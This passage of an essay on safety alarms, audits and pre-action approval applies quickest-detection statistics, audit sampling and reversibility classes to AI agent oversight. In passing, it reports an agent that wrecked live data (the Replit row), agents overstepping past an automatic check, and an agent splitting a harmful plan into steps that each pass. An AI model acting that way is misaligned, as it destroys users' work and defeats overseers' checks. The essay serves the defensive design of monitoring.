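| Flash crash, 2010 | A check for chains of stop orders | An automatic five-second pause | Seconds | A large sale in a market short of buyers | Neither for the E-mini, but individual shares had no common pause |
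| Knight Capital, 2012 | 97 unread emails, then staff watching a screen | Staff, after 45 minutes | 89 minutes before the opening, then seconds | Old code on one server and no firm-wide stop | Both |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Cockpit warnings, then the first crash | Pilots, then regulators after the second crash | About ten seconds in the air, four months on the ground | A forecast of 15 more crashes without a repair | The link from audit to action |
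| Cruise, 2023 | The car's collision software | The same software, which pulled over | Under two seconds | A wrongly classified impact and a map error | The fallback action, then the company's reports |
| Replit, 2025 | The user, who found his data gone | A rollback, afterwards | Less than a second | A development agent could reach live data | No check before the action |
| Anthropic's cluster, 2026 | Staff, who found their jobs gone | Nothing in time | Probably seconds | No certain cause, for lack of a log | Both |

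These cases are a biased sample, because people investigate disasters far more often than alarms that worked. We can't use them to estimate how often either channel fails, but they suggest that different failures need different remedies. At Three Mile Island and with the MAX, specialists had understood the danger from an earlier event, but nobody with the power to act did so. Another warning light in the control room or cockpit would not have fixed that. At Knight and Replit, the harm came so fast that only an automatic stop or a block beforehand could have prevented most of it.

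### Time to act

An alarm can prevent harm only if

detection time + response time < time to irreversible harm.

Response time runs from the signal until the danger stops, so it includes the time someone spends reading the message, interpreting it and deciding what to do. At Three Mile Island, the alarm for water in the sump sounded after 11 minutes, but the crew took another 131 minutes to close the block valve. The alarm was early enough, but the total of 142 minutes was well over the roughly 100 available. When OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot, the run continued for hours after the warning, and a perfect detector would have saved at most 15 minutes.

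A fallback action shortens the time needed to respond. If harm would occur in less than a few minutes, a machine will usually have to take that action and tell a person afterwards. At Knight, a stop had to come within a minute or two to be useful. That is too little time for people to meet and decide, but enough for a program that checks a limit every second.

It can be easier to lengthen the time before harm becomes irreversible. A stockpile of stone beside a cement kiln does this, and so does a saved copy of a database. Lemkin got his data back from such a copy.

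### The price of a faster alarm

Detection takes time because ordinary readings vary. Quickest detection, a branch of statistics, studies how soon a method can detect a change without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. With an alarm threshold of 2, the method detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect a real change sooner, but it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

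The method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It adds the evidence from each new reading to a running score and resets the score to zero whenever it would go negative. The evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is after a change than before it.

The limestone crusher from the Chilean example has a normal index of 90 and a standard deviation of 3. To detect a lasting fall of 3 points, each day CUSUM takes the number of standard deviations the reading is below 90, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running score. A reading of 90 therefore lowers the score by 0.5, and a reading of 87 raises it by 0.5. A single bad day at 81 adds 2.5, which five normal days cancel. If the index stays around 87, the score reaches a threshold of 6.9 in about 14 days.

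In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no method can do much better than this when false alarms are rare. If *γ* is the average time between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence in each reading after the change, the worst-case average delay is at least about ln(*γ*)/*D*. Because the bound is logarithmic, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, describes his proof as the first optimality result of its kind.

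Small faults take much longer to detect. If a fault shifts the mean of a bell curve by *δ* standard deviations, *D* is *δ*²/2, so a fault a third as large takes nine times as long. The next table assumes one false alarm in 1,000 days and a reserve of 450 tonnes of stone.

| Lasting fall in the index | Shortest average delay | Time until the stone runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 1.5 days | 10 days |
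| 3 points | 14 days | 30 days |
| 1 point | 124 days | 90 days |

The alarm sounds early enough for the two larger faults, even if a spare part takes five days to fetch. The smallest fault stops the kiln before the alarm sounds. Allowing a false alarm every 100 days would cut the delay in detecting this fault to 83 days, which leaves two days to spare on average and none in an unlucky run. An engineer who measures the crusher directly could find the fault in an afternoon. Slow, slight deterioration therefore belongs to the audit, even though the readings contain evidence of it.

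We mainly want to know how often an alarm sounds in time, so its average delay can be the wrong thing to minimize. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) notes that the usual criteria may not suit problems where detection after a deadline counts as a miss.

Lorden's limit assumes that the designers know what readings look like before and after the change, and real detectors for AI fall well short of that limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how quickly detectors notice that a language model has started making things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens, or fragments of text. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, and every detector caught fewer than a third of all cases at the false-alarm rate tested.

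AI agents may also fail too quickly for evidence to build up. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to agents' steps. On a benchmark from another project, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset, and the monitor detected only about 5% of failures when tuned to flag at most 5% of healthy runs.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it raises 9.5 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is real. The acceptable rate under industrial guidelines is one alarm every ten minutes per person, so reading them all would take seven people on duty around the clock.

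Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms a day, while improving detection to 100% would add an average of one true alarm every two days. Running a second check with the same error rates on the flagged actions would leave about nine true alarms and one false alarm a day, but only if the two checks made errors independently. Similar models probably would not.

Dubey compared the statistical monitor with an exact check, a program that recalculated an agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned. The exact check caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. An exact check works only for errors that someone can define in advance, so it doesn't replace the monitor entirely.

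False alarms also matter less when responding to them takes little work, so a monitor that triggers a harmless retry can be far more sensitive than one that wakes an engineer. Dubey's system returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and ran it again from there. This recovered 45% of failures, against 16% when the agent simply tried again, and took about one extra model call per run.

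### What an audit can find by sampling

An auditor who can't inspect everything can inspect a random sample. If a fraction *q* of items is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault among *n* items is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

With *q* = 0.5% and *n* = 600, this is about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/*q* items.

An inspection of 600 items is therefore a good way to find a common fault that no alarm covers, such as a permission that one agent in 200 wrongly holds. It has only a 0.6% chance of finding any of the ten harmful actions in a million. The auditor would need to read about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding one. A clean sample of 600 is also easy to overrate, because the million could still contain about 5,000 faulty items.

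The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises half, her chance of finding at least one fault falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that she samples from the whole population. If all the faults are at a single site out of 200 of equal size, and she takes her 600 records from three sites to save travel, her chance is 1.5%.

The auditor must also keep the choice of items secret until she inspects them. If a factory disables a safety guard one day in five, ten visits on random days have an 89% chance of catching this, but ten Monday visits will miss it if the manager knows the schedule and keeps the guard enabled on Mondays. Beer made the same point about prison patrols. The auditor can pick the dates with a random number generator and tell nobody on the site.

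No sample size helps if the fault leaves no trace in the records, as when a plant sends false figures or nobody keeps a log. The auditor then has to inspect the machine, compare two independent records, or ask why a record is missing. If only a few items matter, she can check them all instead of sampling. Knight had eight servers, and a random check of three would have had a five in eight chance of missing the faulty one.

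### Approval before the action

An agent can email a customer list to a stranger in under a second, and no later inspection can undo the disclosure. Neither the alarm nor the audit is fast enough to prevent such actions, so they have to be checked before the agent takes them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states the principle that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

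The simplest check is to ask a person, but people stop reading the prompts if a program asks too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands. Anthropic's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers caught a dangerous command disguised as a routine request 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check caught it 89% of the time.

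That check has limits too. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the check missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had overstepped and wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic. Anthropic does not consider it a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. People can review actions carefully only if there are few of them, so a company needs a way to choose which ones a person should see.

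*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, answer the second question by sorting actions into five classes, R0 to R4. R0 covers actions such as reading a file. R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only if someone has recorded the previous state in full, the agent or its user can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small, accepted difference from the previous state. R4 includes sending content to outsiders and any action the system does not recognise. By default, the system asks for approval for actions in R2 and above.

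In a replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs, the system would have asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. The whole difference came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data. But in the harmless runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times in 8,761 calls, or more than once in every five, which is enough to bring back approval fatigue.

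The classes are also hard to apply consistently. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with the help of an AI, only 75 matched the draft list. Most of the others were higher than the list's, partly because they assumed different things about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

An undo button offers less protection than it seems to, because it can also erase other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file erased changes that a colleague had made since. Deleting a table that an agent had created made a database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row that someone else had added to the table. A safer program would first check for later changes and leave any conflict to a person.

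Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each is ordinary on its own, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. They propose allowing an action only if the system's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds its estimate of unseen risk by a safety margin. The idea is sensible, but the unseen risk is hard to estimate, and they have not yet tested the method on real agents.

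*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military agents, proposes a simpler remedy. Each action gets a score from 0, for fully reversible, to 1, for fully irreversible. When the total reaches a fixed budget, the agent must stop until a person reauthorises it. With a budget of 1, an agent whose file deletions score 0.1 each would have to stop after ten. A single disastrous action still needs its own check, because the budget limits only the running total.

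A person may also lack the facts needed to approve an action. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes collecting those facts from independent sources, much as a pharmacist needs a valid prescription without having to judge the doctor's reasoning. To release new software, an agent would go through these steps:

1. The agent declares the action to a separate program, the hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
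2. The agent collects signed statements from other systems, for example that the tests passed, two reviewers approved and a security scan found no serious flaw.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and applies a fixed rule. It refuses unless everything is in order.
4. The hub carries out the action, or gives the agent permission for that action alone, and records the decision.

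The agent has no permission of its own to release software, so persuasive text won't help it. At Knight, a similar rule could have required each of the eight servers to provide a statement of its software version. But a signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, and the facts may change before the action. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass. Collecting the evidence takes time, so the method suits a software release better than the thousands of small commands that precede it.

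Making an action reversible is often better than requiring approval for it. If the database keeps a complete copy of any deleted table for 30 days, an agent can delete a table without alerting anyone, and auditors have that long to find and undo a mistake. Approval is then necessary only for actions that no copy can reverse, such as payments, messages and releases.

### How the two channels support each other

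An alarm that stops a system should also save the evidence, including the recent log, the software versions and the state of whatever the system was changing. It should then open an audit automatically, because people who have just restored a service are busy and relieved and may not open one themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that about half of the published AI developer policies it reviewed described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. Some of the other developers may have unpublished frameworks.

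The auditor should test the alarm with planted events, as airports test their X-ray screeners. If the alarm catches all 59 planted events, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of events of that kind. Testing the alarm on ordinary traffic would take far longer, because real events are rare.

Thresholds need checking after every major change. Dubey set a monitor's threshold using one language model and then moved the monitor to another, where it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures hardly better than chance. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model. An operator who saw only the false alarms might have switched the monitor off instead of recalibrating it.

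Some alarms are not worth keeping. In the earlier example, about 0.94% of alarms are real. If catching a harmful action saves $100,000, an average alarm is worth $941, well above the $50 price of checking it. If catching one saves only $1,000, the alarm is worth about $9, which is less than the check, and the company should redesign it, automate the response or remove it. The calculation should also include the attention that each alarm takes from the others. An auditor should not remove an alarm merely because it has never sounded, since the boiler's cut-off may be silent for ten years and still be worth having.

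Some audit findings, such as the FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX, should be enough to stop the system even if no alarm has gone off. An organisation can list such findings in advance and set a deadline for escalating each one.

Blame weakens these links by discouraging reports. Suppose staff report 80 of every 100 near misses, but only 20 after a colleague is fired for one. The manager sees reports fall by 75% and may well take this for an improvement. The remaining reports will mostly concern events that nobody could have hidden, which the audit needed least help to find. Tetradian argues that people must be able to use an alarm channel safely, and that misusing it or failing to use it should be treated as a chance to learn. This need not protect someone who falsifies a record, because falsification damages the audit too.

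Automatic restarts can also hide a fault. A program that crashes once an hour and returns within two seconds is available 99.94% of the time, so an availability report looks excellent, but each restart may erase the contents of memory that would have revealed the cause. Restarts are still useful when a service must keep running. They do the least damage if the software saves the evidence first and, after the third crash in a day, for example, stays off until someone has looked at the problem. The boiler's button serves the same purpose, because the burner won't light again until someone has at least seen the red light.

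Adding an alarm after every incident is a subtler mistake, since each addition seems reasonable and leaving it out looks negligent. If a plant adds ten alarms a year and each sounds falsely once a week, after ten years the staff will face 100 false alarms a week from these additions alone. In a real emergency, many of them will sound together, as alarms did at Three Mile Island. Before adding an alarm, an investigator should ask how the recipient would respond and whether they would have time. If there is no good answer, a repair, a safeguard that blocks the action beforehand or a regular inspection would probably be better.

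### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists have debated a similar choice in how legislatures oversee government agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to watch agencies and complain.

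Unlike the alarms above, their fire alarm need not be fast. A complaint may arrive months after an agency's decision. The fire alarm does resemble Beer's algedonic signal in bypassing the agency's own managers. A police patrol is close to his System 3*.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms and that this preference is not neglect. In Magazinnik's summary of the argument in *The Bureaucracy*, complainants bear most of the cost, and members of Congress spend their time on problems that voters care about and for which they can claim credit. The argument is strong on cost, since no regulator could afford to follow every school bus, but a television station and a school district exposed Waymo's violations.

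Relying on complaints works only if the overseer can believe them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who sound the alarm are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review two further problems. Students complain about grades that are too low but not too high, so an overseer who relies on complaints hears about only one kind of error. People with extreme views may also complain so often that the overseer stops listening.

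Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, showed that an overseer can learn from such reports only if at least one of four conditions holds: lying carries a penalty, the overseer can observe that someone has spent money or effort on an action, the informant wants much the same outcome as the overseer, or someone may verify the report. A penalty deters lying more when verification is more likely. Suppose a false complaint would gain a company $5,000 and the fine for lying is $10,000. Lying pays if the chance of exposure is 10%, because the expected fine is only $1,000, but not if the chance is 60%, which raises the expected fine to $6,000.

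In their model, a third party provides the verification, such as a rival with an interest in exposing the lie. Where there is no rival, an auditor can do this instead. An overseer therefore has a reason to keep some patrols even if complaints supply nearly all the leads, because the possibility of an inspection makes complainants more honest. Lupia and McCubbins also allow the overseer to use both methods, and Congress seems to do so. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that its committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies.

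Beer argues for having both alarms and audits because reports leave things out, and his case is strongest where nobody is in a position to complain. No passenger could have known that one bad sensor might push down the nose of a 737 MAX, and Anthropic's contractors had no reason to report that a filter was missing from their conversations. The 1984 argument works for Congress because a legislator who wants to be re-elected loses little by overlooking a danger that no voter has noticed, but someone responsible for a reactor or a fleet of aircraft has to worry about such dangers.

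The cost argument still affects how much patrolling to do. An overseer with 100 inspection days a year might spend 80 on complaints and alarms and 20 on places chosen at random. If she keeps finding serious, unreported faults on the random visits, she should give those visits more days and find out why nobody complained.
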